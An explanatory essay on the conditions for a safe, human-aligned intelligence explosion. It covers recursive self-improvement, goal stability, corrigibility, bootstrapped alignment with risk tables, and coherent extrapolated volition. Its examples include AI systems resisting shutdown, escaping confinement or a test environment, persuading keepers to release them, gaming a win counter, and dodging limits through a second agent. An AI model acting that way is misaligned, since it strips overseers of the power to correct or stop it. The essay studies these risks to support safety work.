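# The Safe Singularity: What a Safe, Human-Aligned Intelligence Explosion Would Require

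## What an intelligence explosion is and what would make one safe

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing AI research. Each generation of systems helps build a better one, which does the research faster, so that years of progress fit into months or less. This process is called recursive self-improvement. It could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

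For about half a century an intelligence explosion was a topic for speculation, but companies now advertise it. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) quotes the start-up Recursive, whose website promises "safe, self-improving superintelligence", and reports that the big AI developers are starting to pursue the same thing. It is much less clear what "safe" means in that promise.

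The older word for the transition is "singularity". The mathematician John von Neumann used it in the 1950s for a point beyond which human affairs, as people know them, could not continue. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993) tied it to the creation of minds greater than human. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses "singularity" for the supposed end state, "intelligence explosion" for the process that leads there, and "recursive self-improvement" for what drives that process. Many people found these ideas far-fetched. The astronomer Martin Rees compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture, and *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) calls his scepticism reasonable because the early claims had neither a formal framework nor observations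 behind them.

### Good's argument and its missing half-sentence

I. J. Good was a British statistician who broke codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with a startling claim: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." His case for an explosion takes up one paragraph and goes like this:

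1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same again, and the run of improvements would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

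The argument depends mostly on step 4. Even if a machine is better than any engineer at designing machines, each improvement may be harder than the one before, and the process might then slow down instead of exploding. Growth models address whether it would. The argument also starts from an ultraintelligent machine that already exists, and Good filled that gap with a guess about cost. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had joked that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that it was "fairly probable" that whoever could build such a machine could get an ultraintelligent one for double the price. It is unclear where the factor of two comes from.

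The documentary filmmaker James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers nearly always drop the condition about docility. For example, the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from MIRI, a research institute devoted to the dangers of advanced AI, ends the quotation at "need ever make". The shortened passage is a forecast about capability and omits that the whole benefit depends on control. The condition is also circular, because Good expected the machine to supply the method of controlling it. People would have to trust its answer before they had the means to check it, and a machine that was not docile could give a false one.

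Good returned to the problem several times and gave different answers. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) thought the result could be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". This concerns the machines' goals, which are separate from docility, or whether they accept control. Good (1962) also wanted there to be only one such machine eventually, with the United Nations in charge of it, because several might come into conflict. By 1998 he had lost his optimism. In a biographical note that Barrat found among his papers, Good suspected that "survival" in his famous opening line should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

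### Degrees of self-improvement

In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event that FAR.AI, an AI-safety nonprofit, had organised. The group had to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. Its members soon noticed that they did not agree on what the term covered. Their questions sort into degrees, according to how much people still do:

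- AI helps humans. AI systems take over some of the steps in building the next model, people do the others, and the whole goes faster. Conitzer thinks this is already true. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same observation in 2025 and called it a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement.
- AI does all the work and humans approve. People supply more hardware and sign off on the steps that the AI proposes.
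- No human takes part. The AI system designs, builds and tests its successor, which does the same.

Humans can sign off on a process that, for practical purposes, runs without them. Conitzer compares this with a judge who must decide on bail and sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple program on a familiar question, people will find it even harder to resist a superhuman system that argues its even more capable successor is safe.

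Conitzer also tried a small experiment. As an ordinary user, he asked a commercial AI to train as large a language model from scratch as it could. It did so after a single prompt with no detail on how to proceed, and when he asked for improvements it tried out several, apparently with some success. The resulting model was nowhere near as good as the one that built it. So the trial shows that AI can carry out many of the steps on its own, and leaves open whether it can produce a successor better than itself. (What the AI companies measure internally is better evidence on that, and a later matter.)

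Zhang and colleagues use a different distinction, taken from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In weak recursive self-improvement, a system gets better at its tasks within a fixed method, and the gains shrink. In strong recursive self-improvement, the system gets better at improving, so the gains can compound. The distinction has little to do with how closely humans are involved, since a fully automated loop may level off after a few rounds while gains may compound in a loop where humans approve every step. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form, and they point to language models that stop improving, or get worse, when they revise their own answers without outside feedback. Some of the central results they cite are from 2023 and 2024, though, which is old for this field.

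### What people mean by a "Safe Singularity"

The phrase "Safe Singularity" has no settled definition. It has several near relatives, and they describe different things.

"Friendly AI" is the oldest of them to come with a theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) in 2000, coined the term. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) defines it as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky then tried to describe the design features and cognitive architecture that would produce one. The definition covers only the machine, not who builds it or with whose permission. According to Alignment Forum's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, researchers dropped the term from around 2015 in favour of "AI alignment", which means that an AI system pursues what the people it should serve intend or value.

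The futurist David Wood presents his book *The Singularity Principles* as practical advice on anticipating and managing technologies that could disrupt everything at once. He counts an AI as dangerous if it has its own volition and a desire to preserve itself, or if people cannot inspect and monitor it. He admits that the border between safe and dangerous systems is hard to draw, and warns that transparency is not a complete solution. His chapter on terminology, Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, includes unpredictable outcomes in the definition of a singularity, which makes it hard for anyone to promise a safe one. The same chapter borrows a contrast from the novelist David Brin. In a "positive singularity", ordinary people can take part in spectacular advances and nothing is compulsory, while in a "negative" one the technology advances just as far, but in ways that people alive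 today would find loathsome.

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman uses "gentle" mainly to mean that change arrives gradually, so that each wonder becomes routine before the next one comes. The word describes the pace of change and how life feels, so a gradual loss of control would also count as gentle. Altman also proposes solving alignment first, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available, without too much of it in the hands of any person, company or country.

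In July 2026, Altman said on a podcast that the singularity had begun. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reports an objection from the analyst Brian Jackson. An AI agent running on OpenAI models had just broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but Jackson pointed out that it was still pursuing a task humans had set and that OpenAI could shut it down. Altman's definition is so gradual that nearly any new capability can count as a sign that the singularity has arrived. Jackson wanted to see machines that set their own goals and sustain themselves.

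### Carlsmith's terms

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more exact than any of these. He works with four goals.

- Safety means avoiding a loss-of-control scenario. AI systems "go rogue", in his sense, when they seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended: they resist shutdown, lie about their abilities, escape from where they run. Control is lost when rogue systems end up as the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead.
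- Benefits means getting access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases and ending poverty.
- Creation means building superintelligent AI agents, that is, systems that act in pursuit of goals.
- Elicitation means becoming able to draw on the main beneficial capabilities of those agents safely.

Solving the alignment problem means achieving all four, while failing at it means failing on Safety. Carlsmith also names two other outcomes that he thinks people should keep in mind.

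| Outcome | Loss of control avoided? | Superintelligent agents built? | Their main abilities safely usable? | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | No | Either way | Either way | Either way |
| Avoiding | Yes | No | Does not arise | Possible by other routes |
| Handling | Yes | Yes | No | Possible by other routes |
| Solving | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The "other routes" matter because getting the benefits of an intelligence explosion may not require running it to the end. Carlsmith suggests AI that answers questions without acting as an agent, AI that is strong in some areas and weak in others, and very fast agents that are only somewhat better than humans. He also mentions agents with no long-term aims, and human minds enhanced by biology, brain-computer interfaces or full emulation on a computer. These routes may be slower or cost more. But if clinical trials and construction limit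 the pace of progress anyway, fast AI at slightly above human level might deliver nearly as much as superintelligence would.

Carlsmith deliberately sets a low standard for solving the alignment problem. One group could meet it while a more careless competitor is about to lose control of its own systems. He defines Benefits only as access, so a totalitarian regime that had safe superintelligence and used it mainly for bad ends would satisfy the definition. He also does not count a voluntary transfer of power to AI as a loss of control, so Safety would hold even if humanity irreversibly handed over all its power, as long as the AIs had not gone rogue.

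### A working definition

For the question of whether a whole civilisation comes through safely, those gaps are too wide. A definition that closes them has three parts. An intelligence explosion is safe if there is good reason, before it starts, to expect that:

- humans keep the power to correct course, so that during the explosion and after it they can notice a mistake, restrain or shut down the systems involved, and choose differently;
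- the benefits are real and shared, so that they actually reach people at large;
- those who decide are entitled to decide, so that whoever starts, speeds up or stops the process has legitimate authority to do it on behalf of those who bear the risk.

Each part can fail while the others hold. The totalitarian regime Carlsmith describes can correct its machines, but its subjects get nothing from them. A company might spread cures across the world with a system that nobody can switch off. A laboratory might do everything else right, including sharing all the benefits, without ever having asked for anyone's consent. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 after earlier work at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Part of the accusation's force comes from the word "our", since the people at risk did not choose to gamble. There is a separate ethical literature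 on what would entitle someone to take that gamble and whose values the machines should serve.

The words "before it starts" are needed because an explosion that nobody understood might still turn out well by luck, and it would be odd to call the decision to start it safe. To justify such decisions, engineers in dangerous industries write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Conitzer holds that nobody yet understands the risks of recursive self-improvement well enough to assert that it is safe.

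The definition is also open to objection, because someone who thinks a wise machine should eventually be free of human correction will find the part about correcting course too strong. Carlsmith assumes that humans should at least know how to prevent rogue behaviour, but he leaves open how much human control over AI is good or even permissible, particularly if AI systems turn out to have moral standing.

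### Three pictures of the outcome

Conitzer's working group listed very different kinds of conditions in a spreadsheet. Some members wanted better cybersecurity, and others wanted a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI with the good of humanity. Another condition, which Conitzer thinks was serious, was that the AI should not take over most of the universe with space probes. He attributes the differences to people having different outcomes in mind, which he sorts into three levels.

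At the lowest level, the explosion yields a stronger version of today's digital AI. It hacks systems and proves theorems far more easily, but reaches the physical world only through existing interfaces. At the next level, AI acts in the physical world by itself, running robot factories and building new ones, but still reasons in terms that people can follow. At the highest level, AI has concepts that humans cannot grasp. Conitzer compares humans at this level to a dog whose owner wants its opinion on moving to Japan or Turkey, when the dog only has views on things like dinner and the park.

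Suppose an AI system has designed a new medicine. If it is only a stronger digital AI, it sends an order to an automated laboratory over the internet, and people can guard that channel by having the laboratory screen its orders and secure its network. Once AI also runs the factory, and its robots are building the next one, screening does little because the system is placing orders with itself. Safety then depends on who controls the electricity and raw materials, and on whether anyone can still physically stop the machines. People can at least read the plan and object to it. If the factory then makes something whose purpose no human can understand, even when the system explains it, then network security, physical security and human approval no longer help. People may still be able to shut the system down, but they have no basis for deciding whether to do so. At this stage, safety depends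 on conditions that people must meet beforehand, about what the system aims at or whether to develop AI that far at all.

If human intelligence is universal, as some people believe, then the highest level is impossible, because humans could eventually understand anything, however slowly. Conitzer doubts that it is universal. He imagines an alien that can predict the result of every experiment in Newtonian mechanics but has so little intuition for the subject that it could never think of the wheel, and he suspects that humans are already in roughly that position with quantum physics. In 1993, Vinge drew a similar distinction between "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, and "strong superhumanity", which differs in kind, since a dog's mind running at high speed would probably never arrive at a human insight. But he thought even the weak kind would defeat confinement, because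 a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards would eventually give them helpful advice that also let the prisoner escape. If he is right, being able to follow an AI's reasoning is not enough to control it.

Expectations inside the industry can be much more modest. Conitzer cites a 2026 post from Anthropic, *When AI Builds Itself*, which predicts that for most people, slow processes such as long-term drug studies and election cycles will still limit how fast things change. He reads this as a forecast well short of incomprehensible AI, and possibly short of AI that acts freely in the physical world. He is not sure that anyone has thought hard about which level is likely. The levels also need not come in order. An AI beyond human understanding might stay out of the physical world and send people plans for a device, which they then build.

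### Steering, pacing and halting

Vinge began his essay by asking whether progress towards superhuman intelligence can be avoided and, if not, whether people can guide events so that they survive. He answered that bans only ensure that someone else gets there first, but that humans still set the initial conditions. The options open to developers and governments can be ranked by how much they restrict the building of more capable systems.

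Steering means letting development continue but setting conditions on how it is done, how fast, and by whom. Examples are a rule that laboratories must harden their networks before they automate their research, and a licence that only some developers can get. Pacing is steering that limits the speed of capability growth, for instance by capping the computing power used for each new generation of models. Halting means stopping the development of more capable systems, either until stated conditions are met or indefinitely. A long halt might be what Carlsmith calls a "costly non-failure", or Safety without Benefits. He would accept that if necessary, but he asks how long anyone could sustain a halt.

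This scale has no sharp boundaries. Pacing with a limit close to zero is effectively a halt, and a halt whose conditions developers can meet within a month looks more like steering. There also may not be one clear moment at which to say yes or no to an intelligence explosion, since AI can take over the research a step at a time. Conitzer notes that people could create such a moment by clearly defining a red line in advance.

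## Keeping AI aligned while AI builds its successors: the theoretical arguments

An AI system that designs its successor also determines, deliberately or by accident, the successor's goals. In an intelligence explosion this would happen many times, and people might understand each round less well than the last. So the first system has to be aligned, and each system has to build a successor that is also aligned.

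### Why a system would keep its goals

One argument is that capable systems will look after the handovers themselves, because they have reason to protect their own goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) listed goal protection among the tendencies he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI, unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he reasoned that a change a system makes to itself affects everything it does afterwards. Faster algorithms would benefit the system for as long as it runs, but an accidental change to its goals would make it act badly, by its present standards, for just as long. It therefore has reason to study itself before changing anything, to make its goals explicit, and to guard them.

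Omohundro argued in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that a robot that values only winning chess games would resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Yudkowsky similarly argued that a person who does not want others to die would refuse a pill that made them enjoy murder.

Omohundro allows for exceptions in which a system would change its own goals. To deter attacks, it might adopt a goal of taking revenge even when that leaves it worse off, and let others see that goal. If it faced destruction, it might accept new goals that keep part of the old ones. He calls such situations rare and artificial, but the second looks fairly ordinary for an AI whose developers can switch it off. People also do things they know will change their values, such as starting a family.

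The argument for goal stability applies to systems that act as if they were maximising a single score, which economists call a utility function. Omohundro thinks self-improvement pushes systems toward this behaviour. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could pay to travel in circles forever, and a system that noticed such a flaw in itself would have reason to remove it. Burden replies that humans do not obviously maximise anything, so human-level intelligence cannot require it. Zhang and colleagues also find no evidence that current language models have complete access to their own structure, and a system can hardly protect goals it cannot read. Goal stability is therefore more plausible for late generations than for the first few.

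Even where the tendency holds, it preserves mistaken goals as well as good ones. The chess robot would also stop people from unplugging it, since an unplugged robot wins no games. If its designers had defined its goal as a high number in the register that counts its wins, it could raise the number without playing, and it would defend that goal just as firmly. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that goals need not be hostile to endanger people. If a very powerful system values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, people cannot expect to survive in the long run.

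Chalmers also saw ways good goals could get lost. In a crisis, a system might have to build a powerful successor too quickly to get the successor's values right. And if Immanuel Kant was right that some values are more rational than others, an intelligent enough successor might reject the values it inherited, for better or worse. Chalmers leans towards David Hume's opposing view that any degree of intelligence can go with any values.

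### What a system cannot prove about its successor

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle to an AI system passing on its goals with certainty, even when those goals are right and the system is trying to preserve them. They studied agents that "tile", meaning that each one approves a successor similar to itself, like repeating tiles on a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that for such agents, trust means having a proof that whatever the later agents conclude will be true.

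Imagine a machine that acts only after it has proved, from a fixed set of rules, that the action serves its goal. It considers building a successor that uses the same rules but works faster and knows more. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one in advance, because the successor will meet situations that the machine cannot foresee. It needs a general argument:

1. The successor will act only after proving that the action is good.
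2. Whatever anyone can prove from these rules is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will be good.

The machine cannot prove step 2 because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which applies to any set of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If the rules allow a proof of "if this claim is provable, it is true", they already allow a proof of the claim itself. A machine that could prove step 2 for all claims could therefore prove every claim, including that one equals two and that a disastrous action is good, which would make its proofs worthless. So a machine whose proofs are worth anything cannot prove that all the proofs of a successor that reasons as strongly as it does are correct.

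A machine can vouch for a successor that is weaker than itself. The machine could start with an extra assumption that the successor's rules are trustworthy. But the successor would have to do without that assumption, and its own successor would need to be weaker still. After some number of generations, a machine could no longer vouch for its successor, while an intelligence explosion needs each generation to be stronger than the last.

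This is an obstacle to proof, and the successor may be sound even though its maker cannot prove it. Later work found ways around the obstacle in special cases. Certain agents that rely on proofs can approve successors like themselves if they can first prove that their environment has some basic convenient properties. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) showed that one well-defined class of environments has these properties, but the real world may not.

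Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine" is a design for a self-improving machine that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues show that no general procedure can decide, for every possible change, whether it is an improvement. They report that today's self-improving systems use statistical tests instead of proofs, trying a change and checking whether the score goes up.

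Testing a system may not show how its descendants will behave. Many self-improving systems are coding agents that edit their own code, and researchers keep the versions that score best on programming benchmarks, hoping these will produce the best descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues find in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's benchmark score does not match its potential for further self-improvement. They studied ability, so their result is not direct evidence about goals. But if a system's current performance is a poor predictor of its descendants' ability, it would be rash to assume that its current good behaviour reliably predicts theirs.

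### Constraints inside the system and around it

Chalmers divided possible precautions into internal constraints, on a system's abilities and values, and external constraints, on its access to the world. He doubted that either would be enough alone.

The simplest internal constraint is to build AI that answers questions or does set tasks but has no goals of its own. Chalmers thought this was useful as a first step but unstable in the long run, because someone would eventually build autonomous systems. The remaining option is to constrain the AI's values. Programmers can write values directly into a system that has an explicit utility function. If a system learns its values, as today's language models do, developers control only the starting point, the learning process and what they reward. Systems based on human brains would at least begin with familiar values, including their flaws, but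 other kinds of AI may well arrive first.

He treated AI that provably stays benign through every generation as an ideal, and thought it optimistic to expect the first very capable systems to meet it. He also suggested a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which the first systems have a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people can study each generation before allowing the next. Omohundro had already considered a similar idea and thought it hopeless, because a capable system would treat its aversion as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a separate agent to do the forbidden work.

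The external constraint Chalmers examined most closely is running the AI in a virtual world from which nothing can leak out. He concluded that this is impossible or pointless, because people must observe the system for it to be useful, and whatever they observe can influence them. A superintelligence that understood human psychology would also know how to persuade them to let it out, for instance by describing the diseases it could cure. To prevent that, its keepers would also have to stop information about humans from leaking in, but even the design of the virtual world contains clues about its designers.

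But early systems are weaker, and Chalmers thought people could confine them, examine them, and gradually relax the barriers if all went well. Confinement would then give people time to check a system's values before it became too capable to confine and those values had to constrain it instead. Developers have since abandoned much of this advice. They train language models on human writing and let them talk to millions of people, so these systems start with the information Chalmers wanted to withhold.

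### Letting each generation align the next

Even if people cannot align a superintelligence directly, they might be able to do it in stages, an idea known as bootstrapping. They would first align a modest system, close enough to their own level for them to check its work. That system would then do alignment research faster than they could and align a somewhat more capable successor, which would align the next. No person or system would have to align something far beyond its own understanding. Chalmers proposed a version of this when he suggested getting the values of the first generation as right as possible and leaving those systems to work out how to perpetuate them. In 2026 the idea is popular in and around the AI companies under the name of automated alignment research.

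Whether alignment lasts across generations depends on how errors accumulate. Suppose each generation has a 2% chance of becoming misaligned without anyone noticing, and that one such failure leaves every later generation misaligned too. (The 2% is illustrative, and nobody has measured the real figure.) If the failures are independent, the chance that all of 20 generations succeed is 0.98^20, or about 67%. If checks caught nine in ten of these failures and people fixed the ones caught, the risk per generation would fall to 0.2% and the chance of success would rise to 0.998^20, or about 96%.

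The second figure assumes that every failure, whatever its cause, has the same 90% chance of being caught. In an automated chain, the checker is likely to be the previous generation or a close relative of the builder. It has had similar training and may have the same mistaken idea of what people want, in which case it would approve successors that inherit the mistake. If the checker shares half of the flaws and misses all of those, the risk per generation is 1.1% and the chance of success is about 80%. If it shares all of them, the chance is 67%, the same as with no checking.

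Testing the checker may not reveal the problem. Researchers can plant flaws and count how many the checker finds, but they can only plant flaws they have thought of. The checker could find 90% of these and still miss every flaw it shares with the AI it checks.

The outcome also depends on whether the task gets harder or easier along the way:

| Assumption about undetected failures | Chance that all 20 generations succeed |
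|---|---|
| 2% in every generation, no further checks | 67% |
| Checks catch nine failures in ten, whatever the flaw | 96% |
| Same checks, but the checker shares half of the flaws | 80% |
| Same checks, but the checker shares all of the flaws | 67% |
| No checks; risk starts at 2% and rises by a tenth each generation | 30% |
| No checks; risk starts at 2% and falls by a tenth each generation | 84% |

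Using each generation of AI to align the next depends heavily on whether the risk of failure falls from one generation to the next. If the risk stays constant, however small it is, a long enough chain will almost certainly fail. If it starts at 2% and falls by a tenth with each generation, the chance that the whole chain succeeds never drops below about 82%. Optimists expect the risk to fall because better systems should be better at alignment research, while pessimists expect it to rise because each successor will be harder to understand than the last.

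It would be hard to show by testing alone that AI will stay aligned as it builds its successors. For a 99% chance of staying aligned through 20 generations, the chance of failure at each generation could be no more than about 1 in 2,000. To show that with the usual 95% confidence, a developer would need about 6,000 independent trials without a single failure.

Failures may be correlated across generations, which can make the whole chain more likely to succeed. If one method produces every generation and there is a 2% chance that the method is flawed, the whole chain has a 98% chance of succeeding. But the outcome then depends entirely on whether the method people choose at the start is sound.

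### The last alignment work that humans do

Conitzer thinks that fully automated bootstrapping always comes down to such a bet. He calls fully automated alignment research a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that does the research is itself alignment work, and it is the last that humans do. Once they step back, the initial system, including the part that does alignment research, is either aligned with humanity or not. Later generations may be very good at alignment, but whatever they try to align their successors with comes from that first system.

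He considers one exception, in which the system might faithfully simulate human beings and consult them as it goes. This would arguably count as further human input, but nobody can do it today. A less faithful simulation would rely on a learned model of what people are like, and that model is part of what people were trying to align.

Conitzer doubts that people could do this last task well. They disagree about what the outcome of self-improvement would look like, and in the past two years leading AI models have shown several new kinds of safety failure that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated. He says an automated alignment process is better than nothing if the explosion is going ahead anyway, but that relying on it would be a "Hail Mary".

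The best reply to the claim that the last job is too hard is that it may be much easier than the job it replaces. People would have to align one system near their own level, whose research they can still read, instead of a superintelligence. That system would not need to be flawless. If its flaws were small and it tried to find and repair them, the risk could fall along the chain, as in the last row of the table. This reply works provided the flaws leave the system willing to repair them, but people would still get only one attempt at the job.

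People could also stay involved and approve each generation. Conitzer does not object to help from AI, but he expects that in a fast explosion people could not keep up with the speed of the process or the complexity of the judgments, even if the AI tried to help. So his argument is very strong against full automation, but its strength against partial automation depends on how much time people have between generations.

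### Barak's doubts about an AI scientist

The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak criticises the same plan on different grounds in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*. In the version he criticises, developers first build an AI that is expert at AI research, then have it solve alignment, and only then deploy powerful AI. He thinks AI should help with safety research and will do more and more of it, but he has two objections to the plan.

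He does not expect a gap between the first step and the last, because AI abilities are uneven, companies in many countries are competing, and some industries adopt AI much sooner than others. He expects people to recognise the arrival of human-level AI only in retrospect, as they do with recessions. By the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, other AI systems will already be in use throughout society, including in places where they could do great harm.

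He also does not believe one brilliant idea will solve alignment. He compares it to computer security, where protection comes from many imperfect layers and much of the work is putting known ideas into use. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for detecting changes to files, in 1996. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used MD5 in 2020. Similarly, an AI excellent at finding software flaws helps little without a system for distributing trustworthy updates. An automated scientist would also have to browse the web and import other people's software, which would give attackers ways in.

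A defender of bootstrapping could say that the gap is partly a matter of choice, because a company can use a system internally for safety research before it sells access to anyone. But competitors may not wait, and systems already deployed will remain. The plan does not really need the missing insight. Millions of copies of a competent researcher could write tests, search for flaws and build monitoring tools, which is the kind of unglamorous work that Barak says is necessary. But they could not make institutions adopt the results, and the long use of MD5 suggests that adoption can take much longer than research.

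Barak proposes spending a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power on safety at all times, instead of planning for a phase in which AI works on safety first. He also thinks humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence. If he is right, the table above is too strict, because one failed chain would not necessarily be fatal.

Conitzer worries about a process too fast for people to follow, while Barak expects gradual change with no clear moment to pause. Because these scenarios are nearly opposite, the two objections are unlikely to apply with full force at the same time. But a developer who slows down or speeds up to avoid one moves closer to the other.

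### Correctable systems and systems with the right values

If a mistake in the first system can spread through every generation, people can try to avoid making one, or they can build systems that let them fix it later. The disposition to accept correction and shutdown is called corrigibility. Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong presented it as a new problem area in a MIRI paper.

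It is surprisingly hard to specify. Burden describes the dilemma with a shutdown button, and the chess robot can serve as a numerical example. Suppose the robot expects to win 100 games if it plays normally.

- If shutdown is worth less to it than those 100 wins, it has reason to stop people from pressing the button.
- If shutdown is worth more, it has reason to make them press it, for example by behaving alarmingly.
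- If shutdown is worth exactly 100, the robot is indifferent, but now it has an incentive to gamble. Take a risky strategy with equal chances of 150 wins and 10 wins, which averages 80. Normally the robot would refuse it. With the button available, it can force a shutdown worth 100 whenever the gamble goes badly, so the average becomes 125.

The dilemma applies to systems that weigh shutdown against their other goals on a single scale. It shows that nobody can make such a system safe just by giving shutdown the right score. Today's language models may not work this way, so the dilemma does not show that they must resist correction.

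If the values are right at the start, goal stability works in people's favour and the system needs no supervision. But people get only one attempt, and leaving out something that matters could be as bad as including something harmful. (Which values to choose is a separate ethical question.) A corrigible system can start with mistakes in its values because people can correct them later. In the chain of 20 generations with a 2% risk of failure each, the chance of success rises from 67% to about 82% if people notice and repair half of the failures before they do lasting harm.

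But corrigibility only works if each system passes the disposition on to its successor and people notice that something is wrong while there is still time to act. It also gives great power to whoever does the correcting.

Barak favours something close to corrigibility. He wants AI to comply with detailed written specifications, much as professionals follow a code of conduct, and to consult broader moral principles only where the specification is silent or unclear. In those cases, it should do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. He accepts that such an AI would never act as Stanislav Petrov did, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a nuclear warning to be false and did not treat it as an attack. Barak would rather have humans write the rules and decide when to break them. He also admits that nobody yet knows how to make compliance reliable enough for high stakes.

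Corrigibility seems the better choice for the early generations, because people are almost certain to have got something wrong and can still judge what needs correcting. It becomes less useful once people can no longer understand the systems, because they then have no basis for deciding when to intervene and depend on the systems' values.

### Conditions that follow

A regulator or an outside auditor could check each of the conditions below before a developer lets AI systems build their successors. None of the conditions requires a proof that every future system will be safe.

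1. The developer has written down what the first system should aim at and which corrections it must accept. Outside testers have looked for departures from this in situations unlike the system's training, and have found no more than a limit set in advance.
2. The system lets people shut it down and change its goals, even in tests where it has good reason to believe that it could stop them. One case of sabotage, or of provoking a shutdown on purpose, means that the developer has not met the condition.
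3. Every successor passes the same tests before it builds or checks anything else, and the failure rate does not rise from one generation to the next.
4. At least one check on each successor comes from people, or from a system whose training differs from the builder's. That check has caught planted flaws that the builder missed.
5. The developer has said how many generations may pass before people review the whole process, and can defend an estimate of the risk per generation that is low enough for that number.
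6. Human reviewers have time to examine the evidence and the power to stop the next generation. They have also used that power correctly in drills, by rejecting flawed successors that someone had slipped in among the sound ones.
7. A fixed share of the developer's computing power goes to safety work, and the tools for monitoring, repairing and withdrawing its systems already function wherever those systems run.

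## Values, power and moral standing: the ethical arguments

An intelligence explosion could still go badly even if a developer met all of these conditions and every generation of AI did what it was supposed to do. The people an aligned AI serves might use it to take over a country. Even if nobody did, people might lose their say in how the world runs because nothing would depend on them any more. The AI systems themselves might also be harmed.

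### Aligned with whom?

If an AI that helps run a country's army answers to its developer, a company commands the army. If it answers to whoever is using it, one officer with a grudge can misuse it. If it answers to the government, it has to know which part. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask what an AI should do if it is instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the President, and the President orders something that may be unconstitutional. The AI would also need to know how sure to be before refusing. An AI that serves humanity as a whole avoids these problems but has a bigger one, because humanity does not give orders and someone has to work out what it wants.

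Some safety researchers consider all this secondary, since nobody can choose what a superhuman AI aims at until somebody knows how to align it with anything. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that, but reply that people still have to choose a target and should work out in advance what an AI does in rare situations where a lot is at stake. A clear and verifiable answer would also matter to rival countries, which would then know how the AI would behave and how much to fear it.

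### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), the best-known attempt to align AI with all of humanity, proposes that a superintelligence should work out what people would want if they were better at judging what to want. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, but his "volition" is box B because he would choose it if he knew the facts.

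The AI would do this for everyone, on much harder questions. It would model what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and if they had matured in one another's company. It would then act where the resulting wishes agreed. Three quantities tell it how far to trust an extrapolated wish:

- Spread is how unpredictable the wish is.
- Muddle is how much the wish contradicts itself.
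- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people share them, so a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity could lose to a strong and clear one of 10%. The AI would need more agreement to make something happen than to prevent something, and it would stop if the wishes were too chaotic. Yudkowsky partly took back these weighting rules in the same document because he feared they would make the programmers' first design too hard to replace. He meant the whole scheme as a starting point. If humanity's volition were that no such AI should exist, the AI would shut itself down.

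The scheme does not lock in the moral views of the people who build it. This is a major advantage, because most past societies accepted things that now look monstrous, and ours probably accepts things that will look monstrous later.

The main objection is that somebody has to decide what makes a person wiser, and that decision can change the result. If one programmer had Fred study science and another had him study scripture, the two Freds might want different worlds. The AI cannot settle this by working out what a wiser Fred would choose, because the dispute is over what counts as wiser. Yudkowsky concedes that different starting definitions might lead to different stable results, and that the programmers' choices could have a huge effect on human destiny. The programmers also choose whose wishes count. Yudkowsky would start with only the people alive today and let them decide whether to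 include chimpanzees.

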